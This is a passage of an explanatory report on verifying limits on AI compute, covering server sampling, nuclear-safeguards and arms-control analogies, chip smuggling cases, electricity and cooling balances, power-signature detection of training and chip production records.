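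### When the list is incomplete

These calculations assume that every undisclosed server is in a listed position. If the operator has put all 269 in an unlisted room, the inspectors could open every machine on the list and find none of them.

A verifier might think there is a 10% chance that the site has 2,150 undisclosed accelerators, and that they are equally likely to be in listed positions or in an unlisted room. A clean sample of 50 listed machines almost rules out the listed positions but gives no evidence against an unlisted room, so the chance of hidden accelerators falls from 10% to 5.4%. Opening all the listed machines would lower it only to 5.3%. After the first 50, the inspectors' time is better spent measuring walls to look for unlisted rooms.

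Inspectors can also check the operator's list against sources that the operator didn't prepare for them, such as building permits, fire-safety plans, builders' drawings and the technicians who move servers around the building. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews, because an employer or government determined to cheat might otherwise stop staff from contacting the verifier.

### What nuclear inspectors changed after Iraq

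Nuclear inspectors had the same problem with incomplete lists. Before 1991, Iraq declared its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors regularly visited the declared facilities at the Tuwaitha research center. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they found a large secret program to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that weren't on Iraq's list.

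The IAEA's agreements already covered all nuclear material in a country, but its routine inspections had concentrated on declared material. In 1997, its board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which countries can adopt on top of their existing agreements. A country that does so must describe every building on its nuclear sites and report related activities that involve no nuclear material, such as making parts for centrifuges. Inspectors can ask to see many more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site for another inspection. They can also wipe surfaces and test the wipes for traces of nuclear material.

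Requiring a state to declare more can reveal what it previously left out. In 2004, in connection with its first declaration under the Additional Protocol, South Korea told the IAEA that its scientists had secretly enriched a small amount of uranium four years earlier.

The protocol also lets the IAEA draw a stronger conclusion. Under the ordinary agreement alone, the agency can conclude only that a country's *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful use. If the protocol is also in force, it can draw what it calls the broader conclusion, that *all* of the country's nuclear material did. It must first find no sign that anyone diverted declared material and no sign of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. The agency reviews this conclusion every year.

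The broader conclusion is a claim of completeness, but it is a judgment based on a wide search and comes with no error rate. A similar conclusion for a data center would be that inspectors had found no sign of undisclosed accelerators. They would also need to report where they had been able to look, because the value of the conclusion would depend on it.

### Counting warheads

START and New START, two treaties that limited American and Soviet (later Russian) nuclear weapons, relied on inspections that resemble the sampling of servers. The two sides exchanged lists of their missiles and bombers, and under New START each item had a unique identifier. New START allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each deployed missile carried. The inspectors then chose a missile, the hosts opened it, and the inspectors counted its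 warheads.

These inspections also depended on a complete list, but each side could check much of the other's list by satellite. A missile silo is large and fixed, so it is hard to build secretly. Missiles on trucks were harder to track. START required each side to keep them within restricted areas when they weren't on the move, and let each side ask the other to display them in the open, where satellites could count them.

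A server is even harder to track than a missile on a truck, because it is used indoors. Wasil and colleagues note that commercial satellites can show details smaller than a meter, including specialized cooling units, and that infrared images can show the heat from a large data center. They add that the IAEA uses satellite images to check what countries report and to plan inspections. Such images could help inspectors notice an undeclared building, but probably not an extra 30 racks inside a declared one.

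### How chips differ from plutonium

Chips are easier to inspect than nuclear material in some ways. An accelerator is a single object that can carry its own key, so a count can be exact. Nuclear plants handle powders and liquids, and measurement errors always leave some material unaccounted for. Accelerators are also bulkier. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, whereas 320 H100s fill 40 servers of about 130 kg each, which together weigh more than five tonnes.

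Other differences favor the cheater. Nuclear work leaves traces that are hard to remove. Iran renovated the Kalaye Electric workshop before letting the IAEA take samples in 2003, but the samples still contained particles of enriched uranium. A room that held accelerators until last week might have suspicious power cables and cooling pipes, but no residue that would prove what the machines were.

Accelerators are also ordinary commercial goods. A gram of undeclared plutonium is suspicious anywhere, but a crate of GPUs could belong to a hospital or a film studio. And chips can contribute to a computation from another building, so even a perfect count of one site doesn't limit the size of the cluster unless the verifier also monitors its cables. (Finding sites that nobody has declared is a separate task.)

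### Keeping the count valid between visits

An inspection shows what was in the building that day. The operator could install the 269 servers a week later, use them for a 90-day training run and remove them before the next inspection.

Inspectors can use seals to show whether anyone has opened something since their last visit. For decades, the IAEA has used a type of seal with a metal cap that closes over the ends of a wire. The inside of the cap has a unique pattern of scratches, which the agency photographs beforehand. When an inspector removes the seal, the agency compares the scratches with the photograph to check that nobody has replaced the seal. In a data center, inspectors could seal unused rooms, empty racks and spare network ports.

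Seals are less useful on racks in operation, because technicians would often have to break them to make repairs. It may be easier to watch the building's doors. Servers are heavy and arrive by truck, so cameras at the loading docks could record every delivery, and inspectors could compare the recordings with the operator's list of replacements. American inspectors did something similar at a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, where they monitored what came out of the gates from 1988 to 2009.

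Cameras can fail, so the verifier would also need to visit at unpredictable times. If it visited a data center once every 30 days on average, the chance of at least one visit during a 90-day run would be 1 − e^−3, or about 95%. But if it had only the 18 inspections a year that New START allowed, and spread them at random over 100 data centers, the chance of visiting a particular one in those 90 days would be about 4%.

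The notice period matters too. If a team needs half an hour to remove a server, ten teams could clear all 269 in about 13 hours, which is within the IAEA's usual 24 hours' notice but too long for two hours' notice. Under the START treaties, hosts had to stop moving the relevant missiles out of a base soon after inspectors named it, and a similar freeze could apply to a data center's loading docks.

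### Checks on exported chips

Governments already inspect buyers of sensitive goods. Wasil and colleagues describe Blue Lantern, a US State Department program that checks buyers of US arms exports before licensing, between licensing and shipment, and after delivery. BIS, the US agency responsible for chip exports, makes similar end-use checks on accelerators.

End-use checks mostly look for missing chips. If a company bought 10,000 accelerators and only 8,000 are on the premises, it may have sent the rest to a banned buyer. Inspectors have little reason to worry about finding more than 10,000. But the missing 2,000 may now be undisclosed accelerators elsewhere, so the checks can still contribute to an upper bound on chips at other sites.

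Smugglers have cheated in ways that an inspection of labels would miss. In late 2024, according to Liberal.gr's *Nvidia*, NVIDIA asked the server makers Supermicro and Dell to spot-check customers in Southeast Asia. A person close to Supermicro said that smugglers copied the serial numbers of servers they had bought and attached them to other machines when they expected a check. Five smugglers told The Information, a technology news site, that Supermicro's checks hadn't caught them.

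Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) describes a March 2026 US indictment that alleges a larger deception. Prosecutors say that an intermediary bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, that about $510 million of these went to China within a few weeks in 2025, and that the accused used replica servers to fool inspectors. No court has ruled on these claims. A replica without a genuine chip couldn't sign an inspector's nonce, so the attestation test should expose it unless it can relay the nonce to the real server.

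The best-documented recent case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) gives the dates the US government has published. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked NVIDIA for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025, BIS agents and Singaporean officials made an on-site check and interviewed the company's chief executive. NVIDIA stopped selling to Megaspeed the same month. The government has not announced charges, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

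In late 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended the company's dealings with Megaspeed, saying that "we've studied all their deployments of our GPUs and counted every one" (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). But at a Senate hearing on 3 December, he said that NVIDIA had put Megaspeed on its no-sale list after Megaspeed blocked some inspections of shipments (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). Both statements can be true, because a count of deployed GPUs doesn't include servers that the inspectors never saw. Huang added that NVIDIA had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, but was still investigating.

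### Fleet Intelligence

On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would rely more on software for such checks. Mint's *Nvidia announces expanded national security, export control compliance programs* quotes its statement that neoclouds outside the United States will have to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence, which lets them verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. (Neoclouds are companies that specialize in renting out computing power for AI.) NVIDIA also says it will continue physical checks after shipment "to ensure that products remain where they are permitted to be."

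The requirement is a change of policy. When NVIDIA announced the software in December 2025, it was an optional service for monitoring data center equipment. By early November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enroll to become official NVIDIA partners, but NVIDIA didn't automatically receive location data from every user. According to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*, NVIDIA has not disclosed how it will enforce the new requirement or what the penalties will be.

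According to NVIDIA, the operator uses the tool by installing a small program, called an agent, on each machine that contains GPUs. After enrollment, the agent sends data on the machine's chips, temperature, power use and faults to an online service, where the operator can see its whole fleet. The service also attests GPUs daily or on request, but only those of the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. For the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, it provides an inventory without attestation, so an auditor has to trust software on a machine that the operator controls.

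According to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*, NVIDIA says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. Like a count of attestation reports, that number is a lower bound, because it includes a machine only if someone has installed the agent and enrolled it.

The 100,000 can't be close to the total either, since NVIDIA says its cloud service alone has hundreds of thousands of GPUs. Smuggled chips are among the least likely to be enrolled. Engadget's *NVIDIA's new chief compliance officer will report directly to Jensen Huang* mentions that Bloomberg found evidence of restricted Blackwell GPUs in a Chinese data center. The operator of that data center would have little reason to enroll them for a US audit.

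Enrolling a million GPUs in the service would raise the lower bound but wouldn't establish an upper bound. To establish one, NVIDIA would have to compare the enrolled chips with all those it has sold, or inspectors would have to search each site for machines that aren't enrolled. The service would make such a search easier, because an inspector could arrive with a list of enrolled GPUs and ask about any other accelerator in the building.

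### Secrecy, cost and refusal

Operators may object that inspectors will see trade secrets or military work. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without enough restraint could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power. They recommend technologies that keep models, data and code confidential.

Counting accelerators exposes less sensitive information than checking what they compute. The operator can shut down a machine and clear its memory before the operator's technicians open it, and can cover parts irrelevant to the count. New START similarly let hosts cover warheads as long as inspectors could still count them. Under the Additional Protocol's provision for managed access, a country can restrict what inspectors see to protect commercial secrets, but the restrictions must not prevent inspectors from checking for undeclared nuclear material.

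The exceptions have to be small compared with the violation inspectors are looking for. If the operator could keep 5% of the 4,019 positions closed, it would have 201 places to hide servers, enough for about 1,600 accelerators. For a closed position, the inspectors would need other evidence, such as a scan showing the machine is too small or too light to contain eight accelerators.

A visit would probably cause only modest disruption. Opening a server can interrupt the whole training run, so it would make sense to open all 50 during one pause. If all the attested accelerators stopped for six hours, the site would lose 0.3% of a 90-day run. Frequent visits to many sites would be a greater burden, mainly because inspectors would need training, travel and permanent access to the cameras.

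Access is the hardest problem between rival states. Wasil and colleagues expect a country's willingness to accept inspections to depend on how much it distrusts the other side and how seriously it takes the risks of AI. Inspections can also stop after a country has agreed to them. New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, three years before it expired.

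Baker and colleagues point out that refusing an inspection can itself be informative. In nuclear verification, other parties can presume that a country that won't cooperate is hiding a violation, and an AI agreement could make refusal itself a violation. NVIDIA responded similarly to Megaspeed when it stopped sales after the blocked inspections, without proof of smuggling.

The US government took longer to act. According to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its Entity List, which requires approval for exports to the company, on 23 November 2026. That was 17 months after the on-site check, long enough for five 90-day training runs. If an agreement treats refusal as a violation, it also needs a deadline for the response.

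## How tight a bound do electricity and cooling give?

A meter on the site's main supply records the electricity used by every chip behind it, including chips that don't attest and accelerators installed after an inspection. The verifier can subtract the consumption of the declared equipment and calculate how many more accelerators the rest could power.

### The electricity balance

Some of a data center's electricity goes to cooling, lighting and losses in power conversion. The industry measures this with power usage effectiveness (PUE), the site's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. At a PUE of 1.2, a site needs 1.2 MW from the grid for every megawatt of computing.

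Let P be the total power on the meter, L the load of the declared computing equipment, and w the power that one hidden accelerator needs, including its share of the server around it. The number of hidden accelerators at the site, h, then satisfies

h ≤ (P / PUE − L) / w.

Suppose the imaginary site draws 50 MW and has a PUE of 1.2, so 41.7 MW reaches its computing equipment. The 30,000 attested accelerators use 1.2 kW each, or 36 MW in total. Storage, network switches and other declared equipment use 2.5 MW. That leaves 3.2 MW, enough for about 2,640 more accelerators at 1.2 kW each. The operator needs only 2,150 to reach 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, so the bound is too loose to rule this out.

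The 3.2 MW could be going to hidden accelerators or to inefficient cooling, and the verifier can't tell which with only the main meter. If the site's true PUE were 1.3, the declared equipment alone would account for the whole 50 MW.

The balance is more useful when an operator would have to hide most of its cluster. If the operator had attested only 10,000 accelerators, it would need more than 22,000 hidden ones to reach the same threshold. With the same PUE and other equipment, the site's electricity use would rise from about 17 MW to 49 MW, which no plausible error in the PUE could explain.

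### How errors change the bound

The table shows what happens to the 2,640 if one of the verifier's assumptions is wrong.

| Difference from the assumptions | Unexplained computing load | Accelerators it could power |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 MW | 2,640 |
| The meter reads 0.5% too low | 3.4 MW | 2,810 |
| Other equipment uses 2.0 MW, not 2.5 MW | 3.7 MW | 3,060 |
| Governed accelerators use 5% less than declared | 5.0 MW | 4,140 |
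| The true PUE is 1.15 | 5.0 MW | 4,150 |
| Hidden accelerators do the same work with half the power | 3.2 MW | 5,280 |
| The last three together | 6.8 MW | 11,300 |

Random errors would partly cancel, but an operator that wants to hide accelerators can push several of these quantities in the same direction. A safe upper bound therefore has to use the worst plausible value of each.

The meter adds only a little uncertainty. Under normal load, an electricity meter of accuracy class 0.2 may be wrong by 0.2%, and one of class 1 by 1%. At 50 MW, these errors correspond to about 70 and 350 accelerators. The transformers that reduce the current for the meter add their own error.

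The PUE matters much more. Very large data centers can achieve values as low as 1.1, according to Dialogue Earth's *Can Malaysia's AI data centres go green?*. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) similarly puts computing equipment at up to 90% of a site's load, which implies a PUE of about 1.11. A verifier that can't rule out a PUE as low as 1.1 has to allow for about 5,800 hidden accelerators at the imaginary site.

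PUE also changes with the weather. In The Straits Times' *Malaysian data centres guzzle more power as temperatures soar* (2026), the head of Malaysia's Energy Commission says cooling systems need a lot more energy in hotter weather. Data centers used a record 9.3% of the country's power in the second week of August 2026, compared with an average of 7% for the year. New data centers could explain part of that increase, so the increase doesn't show how much PUE changed.

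Suppose the imaginary site's PUE is 1.15 in cool months and 1.25 in hot ones. The declared equipment alone would then draw 44.3 MW in cool months and 48.1 MW in hot ones. This difference of almost 4 MW exceeds the 3.1 MW that 2,150 hidden accelerators and their cooling would add at a PUE of 1.2.

Using the yearly average can make the upper bound too low. If the site has 2,150 hidden accelerators in a cool month, the meter shows 47.2 MW. A verifier that divides this by the yearly average of 1.2 would calculate that the site has at most about 720 hidden accelerators, a third of the actual number.

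The verifier can avoid relying on the PUE by metering the cables that supply only the computing equipment. But the operator could connect hidden accelerators to a circuit labeled as cooling. The verifier would then have to check that the pumps and chillers on that circuit account for all the power it draws.

### How much do the declared accelerators use?

The verifier also needs to know how much electricity the governed accelerators use, which manufacturers' ratings can overstate. Vercellino and colleagues cite tests by Latif and colleagues in which eight-GPU H100 servers peaked at 8.4 kW, 18% below the rated 10.2 kW. That is 1.05 kW per accelerator instead of 1.275 kW. The tests involved training an image classifier and a 13-billion-parameter language model, so other workloads may use more.

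If the governed accelerators at the imaginary site each used 1.05 kW instead of the declared 1.2 kW, the unexplained load would rise from 3.2 to 7.7 MW, enough to power about 7,300 hidden accelerators of the same kind.

Power consumption also depends on the task. Vercellino and colleagues report that Patel and colleagues found about 3% of power capacity unused at peak load in training clusters, but about 21% in clusters running finished models. An operator could free power by declaring that accelerators were training when they were answering customers. If half of the governed accelerators were misdeclared in this way and used 18% less power than declared, they would free 3.2 MW, enough for 2,700 hidden ones.

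Slowing the governed accelerators down frees even more power for the amount of work lost. Baker and colleagues point out that a chip's speed rises in proportion to its clock rate, while its power use rises faster than that. NVIDIA rates the H100, without the rest of its server, at 700 W, so 30,000 of them use 21 MW. If we assume for simplicity that power use rises with the cube of the clock rate, running them 5% slower would save 3 MW. The operator would lose the work of 1,500 accelerators but could power 2,500 hidden ones without changing the reading on the main meter.

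The same effect lets hidden accelerators do more with less power. Newer chips also do more work per watt. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* lists NVIDIA's B200 at 1,000 W. The B200 does about 2.25 times as much 16-bit arithmetic per second as an H100, so it needs roughly 37% less power for the same work. Running it more slowly could bring the saving close to 50%.

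The verifier could measure the governed accelerators' consumption by having the operator pause them and seeing how far the main meter's reading falls. But the operator could switch off the hidden accelerators at the same moment. The verifier would then attribute the whole drop to the governed accelerators and overestimate L.

The accelerators' own power sensors don't solve the problem either. Vercellino and colleagues cite NVIDIA documentation that suggests an error of 5%. If the sensors on all the H100s were off by 5% in the same direction, the total error would be about 1 MW, enough for 875 accelerators. More seriously, the operator's software reads these sensors, so the operator could report any figure. The governed accelerators therefore need meters that the verifier controls.

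### Measuring the heat

Almost all the electricity that a computer uses turns into heat. In a water-cooled data center, the verifier can measure how much heat the water carries away:

heat flow = mass flow × specific heat × temperature rise.

The specific heat of water is 4.19 kJ per kilogram per kelvin (a kelvin is the same size as a degree Celsius). If 1,000 kg of water passes through the computing halls every second and warms by 10 K, it carries

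1,000 kg/s × 4.19 kJ/(kg·K) × 10 K ≈ 42 MW.

The declared computing equipment accounts for 38.5 MW. The remaining 3.4 MW could come from about 2,800 hidden accelerators, close to the number from the electricity balance. This calculation doesn't require the PUE if all the heat from the computing halls enters the water.

Measuring the heat carried away by the cooling water requires precise thermometers. An error of 0.2 K in the temperature rise corresponds to 0.84 MW, or about 700 accelerators, and a 1% error in the water flow corresponds to another 350. The mismatch between the two thermometers is what matters, because if both read half a degree too high, the difference is still correct. The verifier can cancel a constant mismatch by swapping the thermometers halfway through the measurement and averaging the results. Halving the water flow through the halls would double the temperature rise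 and halve the effect of a 0.2 K error.

The operator might also misstate the coolant. Many liquid-cooled servers use water mixed with about 25% glycol, which carries roughly 5% less heat than pure water for the same flow and temperature rise. If the operator declared this mixture but used pure water, the verifier would underestimate the heat by about 2 MW, or 1,750 accelerators. Testing a sample of the liquid would prevent this.

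The main advantage of measuring heat is that it works wherever the electricity comes from. Baker and colleagues warn of hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators, and suggest heat emissions and cooling equipment as cross-checks. If the 2,150 hidden accelerators at the imaginary site ran on a generator, the main meter would show only the declared load. The cooling water would still carry an extra 2.6 MW and warm by 9.8 K instead of 9.2 K, a difference too large for a thermometer error of 0.2 K to mask.

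A diesel generator would also need frequent fuel deliveries. It would burn about a quarter of a liter per kilowatt-hour, so running the accelerators for 90 days would take 1.4 million liters, or 46 tanker trucks of 30,000 liters each. A gas pipeline would be less conspicuous than the trucks.

Storing the heat would hide it only briefly. A tank holding 1,000 cubic meters of water could absorb the hidden accelerators' heat for about four and a half hours before it warmed by 10 K. If the operator then cooled the tank with the monitored cooling system, measurements over several weeks would include that heat.

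It would be easier to give the hidden accelerators their own cooling. A side room with a separate water loop would not raise the main loop's temperature. Cooling the room with outside air would avoid pipes, but if the air warmed by 15 K, the room would need about 140 cubic meters of it every second. Inspectors would have a good chance of finding fans and ducts of that size, but they would have to look for them, because the heat meter measures only the loop it is on.

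Water consumption gives a much looser bound. Baker and colleagues cite 1,800 to 2,900 liters per hour for each megawatt of evaporative cooling, while data centers that use chillers may need no water. If the imaginary site evaporated 98,000 liters per hour, its load could be from 34 to 54 MW. The difference would power about 17,000 accelerators.

Cooling equipment can also show how large a site might be. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that the research organization Epoch AI treats cooling infrastructure as the key feature that separates data centers from other buildings. The equipment's capacity limits how much heat a site can remove, but operators install spare units. If the imaginary site could remove 50 MW, 20% more than it needs to, capacity alone would allow about 9,600 hidden accelerators.

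Converting a site's size into a number of accelerators adds another error. *How to Catch a GPU* equates 10 MW with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 1 kW each. By that rule, the 50 MW site would have 50,000 accelerators, 20,000 more than it has declared. The rule works for estimating which facilities are large enough to find, but is too rough for checking a declaration.

### Meters closer to the chips

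Baker and colleagues expect measurements to become more accurate as the meters move closer to the chips. A meter on the whole site also measures the power used by processors, network equipment and cooling, so the verifier has to estimate and subtract each of these. A few standard meters are enough for a whole data center, but measuring individual chips precisely might require a new component between each chip and its power supply. Between these extremes, they suggest metering the power distribution units that supply the servers.

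The verifier could use a separate meter for each server to check a machine that the operator declares as storage. An ordinary storage server might use about 1 kW, but Latif and colleagues measured up to 8.4 kW for a server with eight H100s. An error of 1% at 8.4 kW is 84 W, far less than one accelerator uses. The operator could run the hidden accelerators slowly to reduce the difference, or declare the machine as another kind of powerful server. An unlisted power cable would bypass the meter, so Baker and colleagues think inspections may still be necessary.

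Electricity use doesn't translate directly into computation. Baker and colleagues note that an AI chip may run at anywhere from less than 1% to about 90% of its theoretical speed, depending on the workload, the hardware and the software. They describe three ways to compare the measurements with an operator's declared work.

One method is to count the hours that the chips are active and assume that they do the declared work efficiently. At the imaginary site, 30,000 accelerators are active for a total of 64.8 million hours in 90 days. The operator declares 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 40% of what the chips could do at peak in those hours. If the verifier assumes 50%, which Baker and colleagues call common for training, the declared work accounts for only 51.8 million hours. The verifier would then count the other 13 million hours as possible secret work, equivalent to 6,000 accelerators running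 for the full 90 days, even though the operator has been honest. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help operators reach the assumed efficiency, perhaps for a fee, since operators would save on electricity.

Another method is to multiply the energy that the chips use by the number of operations they do per joule. The operations per joule depend on the type of arithmetic, the clock rate, the temperature and how often the chip fetches data from memory. The imaginary site's declared total is only 7% below 10^26 FLOP, so a 10% error in the operations per joule could hide a violation. The verifier might also get several possible answers, because the same electricity use could correspond to one amount of training or a different amount of inference.

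Baker and colleagues' remaining method checks whether each chip's power use follows the pattern expected from its declared task. The operator might find a way to produce the same pattern in less time and use the time saved for secret work. They think it would be valuable to test whether such attacks are possible.

### Recognizing training from its power use

Two studies from late 2026 show how much these patterns reveal. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 and recorded 930 five-second samples while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models not in its training data.

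Training was easiest to recognize when the chip updated the model's parameters, which briefly lowers its power use. Gargiulo and Kulp tried four ways of disguising training, such as mixing it with inference or slowing it down. These disguises cut training speed by 28% to 69%. A classifier prepared for other disguises, but not the one being tested, still detected at least 99% of the training under three of the four.

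The disguise that was hardest to detect combined inference with updates to a small set of added parameters. The classifier detected it 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule that checked for the brief drop in power raised the detection rate to at least 98%.

This method can't count accelerators. The probe measures only changes in current faster than about 34 times per second, not steady current, and the classifier ignores the signal's overall strength. The verifier also has to know where a chip is to put a probe on it. For an upper bound, the method is useful for checking what the governed accelerators do, but Gargiulo and Kulp tested it on only one accelerator.

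In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tried to detect training from a meter on the whole facility. When many accelerators train together, they compute at high power, then exchange data at lower power, and repeat this step about once a second. The site's consumption therefore rises and falls with each step. The length of a step drifts over time, so the researchers adapted a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a signal as its frequency changes.

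Tests of the method used simulated power data, because data-center operators rarely publish real measurements. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96% of runs within five minutes, with false alarms in 1% of the observations without a main training run. The meter had to take at least two readings per second and average each over no more than half a second. An ordinary billing meter, which typically records one total every 15 or 30 minutes, would miss the rhythm.

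Of the eight disguises that Kimpson and colleagues tested, only large changes in the amount of work per step hid much of the training. The most effective version hid training in 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the detection method still detected 87% of the runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. In an experiment with a 30-million-parameter model, this disguise nearly doubled the computation needed to reach the same result.

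A battery between the accelerators and the meter could smooth out the rhythm of their power draw without slowing the training. Kimpson and colleagues suggest measuring the battery's own power flow, or moving the meter between the battery and the accelerators. The operator can't use a battery to get around the electricity balance, because over 90 days it can't supply much more energy than it takes from the grid.

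The facility-level method is designed to find a site's main training run. In the simulations, that run usually accounted for 90% of the AI workload's peak power, and at least 20% in the tests that reduced its share. The 2,150 hidden accelerators would use only about 6% of the imaginary site's computing power. Kimpson and colleagues also counted several small training runs, which together used 5% of peak power, as normal activity that the method should ignore.

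The imaginary site also has a declared training run, so a training rhythm there wouldn't be suspicious. Kimpson and colleagues say that determining the run's size would require measuring total energy, which they consider a weak limit on computation if the operator is trying to cheat. If the hidden accelerators were generating answers for reinforcement learning instead of training a model, they might not produce this rhythm.

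For a similar reason, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that classifying work from measurements such as power use is likely to be difficult when the operator is a state that wants to evade detection. Temporary access to the operator's code could make it feasible, because the verifier could record the measurements that the declared work produces on the operator's own chips.

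### Chips or electricity?

Baker and colleagues propose using power meters at known data centers, but they don't think an agreement should be based on accounting for electricity. They compare AI's inputs by how specialized each is and how much physical space and infrastructure it requires. A specialized input is easier to monitor without intruding on unrelated activities. High-end AI chips are relatively specialized, and large numbers of them need a data center.

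Electricity needs large infrastructure, but almost everyone uses it. Power lines take up much less space than power plants, so tracing a plant's output to every user may be hard. AI data centers stand out because they use a lot of power in a small area, and some have their own substations. But an operator could make its accelerators less conspicuous by spreading them over several buildings.

At a national scale, the hidden accelerators' electricity use would be too small to notice. Vercellino and colleagues report that US data centers used about 176 TWh in 2023, an average of 20 GW. The 2,150 accelerators and their cooling would add 3.1 MW, or about one part in 6,500. Baker and colleagues expect sensors of this kind to be especially likely to miss such small amounts.

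The two positions are compatible, because the meters would help check a list of chips rather than replace it. If the list omits chips at a known site, consumption there may be higher than the listed chips can explain. But the verifier has no meter at an unknown site.

### Malaysia's disclosure plan

On 12 November 2026, trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani announced plans for a law that would make Malaysian data centers disclose their GPU imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). The government also wants to know who operates each data center and where it is. It had approved 117 projects, 55 of which were already operating.

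The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that the Digital Ministry is drafting a data center bill and expects to present it to Parliament in 2027, if the government approves it.

The plan is mainly a response to smuggling. Johari said that some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centers, imported GPUs and then re-exported them. In *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026), he says that chips under US restrictions have to be for domestic use. Officials would therefore look for data centers that use too little electricity. With the imaginary site's figures, 10,000 imported accelerators should add about 14 MW. A much smaller increase could mean that some have left the country, though Tom's Hardware notes that companies may also be slow to install imported GPUs.

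An upper bound requires the opposite check, for sites that use too much electricity, and the plan has a serious gap here. Johari told the Malaysian newspaper The Star that operators would have to declare only GPUs subject to US export controls. A data center could therefore have thousands of other accelerators, such as Chinese ones, without declaring them. Officials who noticed unexplained electricity use couldn't conclude that the operator had broken the disclosure rule.

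Tom's Hardware considers it "virtually impossible" to accurately determine the number of accelerators from electricity use alone. Officials would also need to know the PUE, the types of GPU and what other equipment the servers contain. For example, 10,000 B200s and about 14,300 H100s have the same total rated power, 10 MW. Johari didn't say whether operators would have to disclose models and serial numbers, or whether officials would inspect the sites.

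Malaysia also plans to charge data centers for electricity capacity that they reserve but don't use. In Johari's example, a site that reserves 100 MW and uses 50 MW would still pay for the other 50 MW. At the imaginary site's power use per accelerator, that spare capacity could power almost 35,000 more accelerators. If the charge leads operators to reserve less, the grid connection would set a tighter limit on how many accelerators they could add without another source of power.

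## Can production records and searches bound the chips held elsewhere?

Readings from an electricity meter can bound only the number of accelerators powered through it. Training can span several sites, so an operator whose building passes every inspection can still use accelerators in a warehouse across the country. To put an upper bound on the size of a training run, the verifier also needs to bound the number of chips at sites it has never visited.

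### The production balance

One way to get that limit is to start from the total number of chips in existence. Let M be the number that manufacturers have made, D the number whose destruction the verifier has confirmed, and K the number the verifier has located at monitored sites. The number of hidden chips, H, then satisfies

H ≤ M − D − K.

Suppose factories have made 1,000,000 chips, and inspectors have watched 50,000 being destroyed and found 900,000 in monitored data centers. At most 50,000 chips can then be hidden worldwide. The calculation for a single country is the same, except that the verifier adds imports and subtracts exports.

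The balance is sensitive to errors because it subtracts large numbers to get a small one. If the factories had actually made 1,020,000 chips, or 2% more, the ceiling would rise by 40%, from 50,000 to 70,000. Also, if operators could claim without confirmation that 5% of their chips had failed and gone to a recycler, they could move that many to a hidden site.

A chip smuggled from Malaysia to China makes both countries' balances wrong. Smuggling doesn't change the number of chips in the world, so the world balance goes wrong only if the verifier still counts the chip as located in Malaysia.

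### Why a few factories make the count possible

*How to Catch a GPU*, by Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten, argues that governments could track new chips because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits.

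Component records can also expose false production figures. Epoch AI estimates how many processor and packaging wafers the leading chip designers use each quarter, and the dollar value of their high-bandwidth memory. A verifier with the memory makers' own records could count the memory stacks directly. An H100 has five, so 5 million stacks can supply at most a million H100s. A manufacturer hiding some of its output would need its suppliers to hide some of theirs too.

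Koopmanschap and Barten would track every new chip from fabrication to installation in a monitored facility, and halt production at any factory that governments couldn't track. They expect this to work for now, since a secret factory couldn't yet make frontier AI chips. The verifier would then have to search only for chips that already existed when the agreement began.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also recommends tracking chips instead of relying on finding secret data centers. Such sites may be hard to detect, and advances in distributed training will let many of them work as a single cluster.

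### What researchers have traced so far

Koopmanschap and Barten apply the balance to Epoch AI's data, which cover 20.2 million frontier AI chips. The table shows how the remainder depends on what counts as tracing a chip.

| Evidence accepted | Traced | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| An identified facility | About 3.0 million (15%) | 17.2 million |
| A known owner | 15.7 million (78%) | 4.5 million |
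| A known owner, after further tracing that they consider likely to succeed | About 19 million | On the order of 1 million |

Of the 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese companies and 3.36 million to other owners, some unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten use the final million as a rough bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster. This bound is a judgment about how much more researchers could trace, not a calculation.

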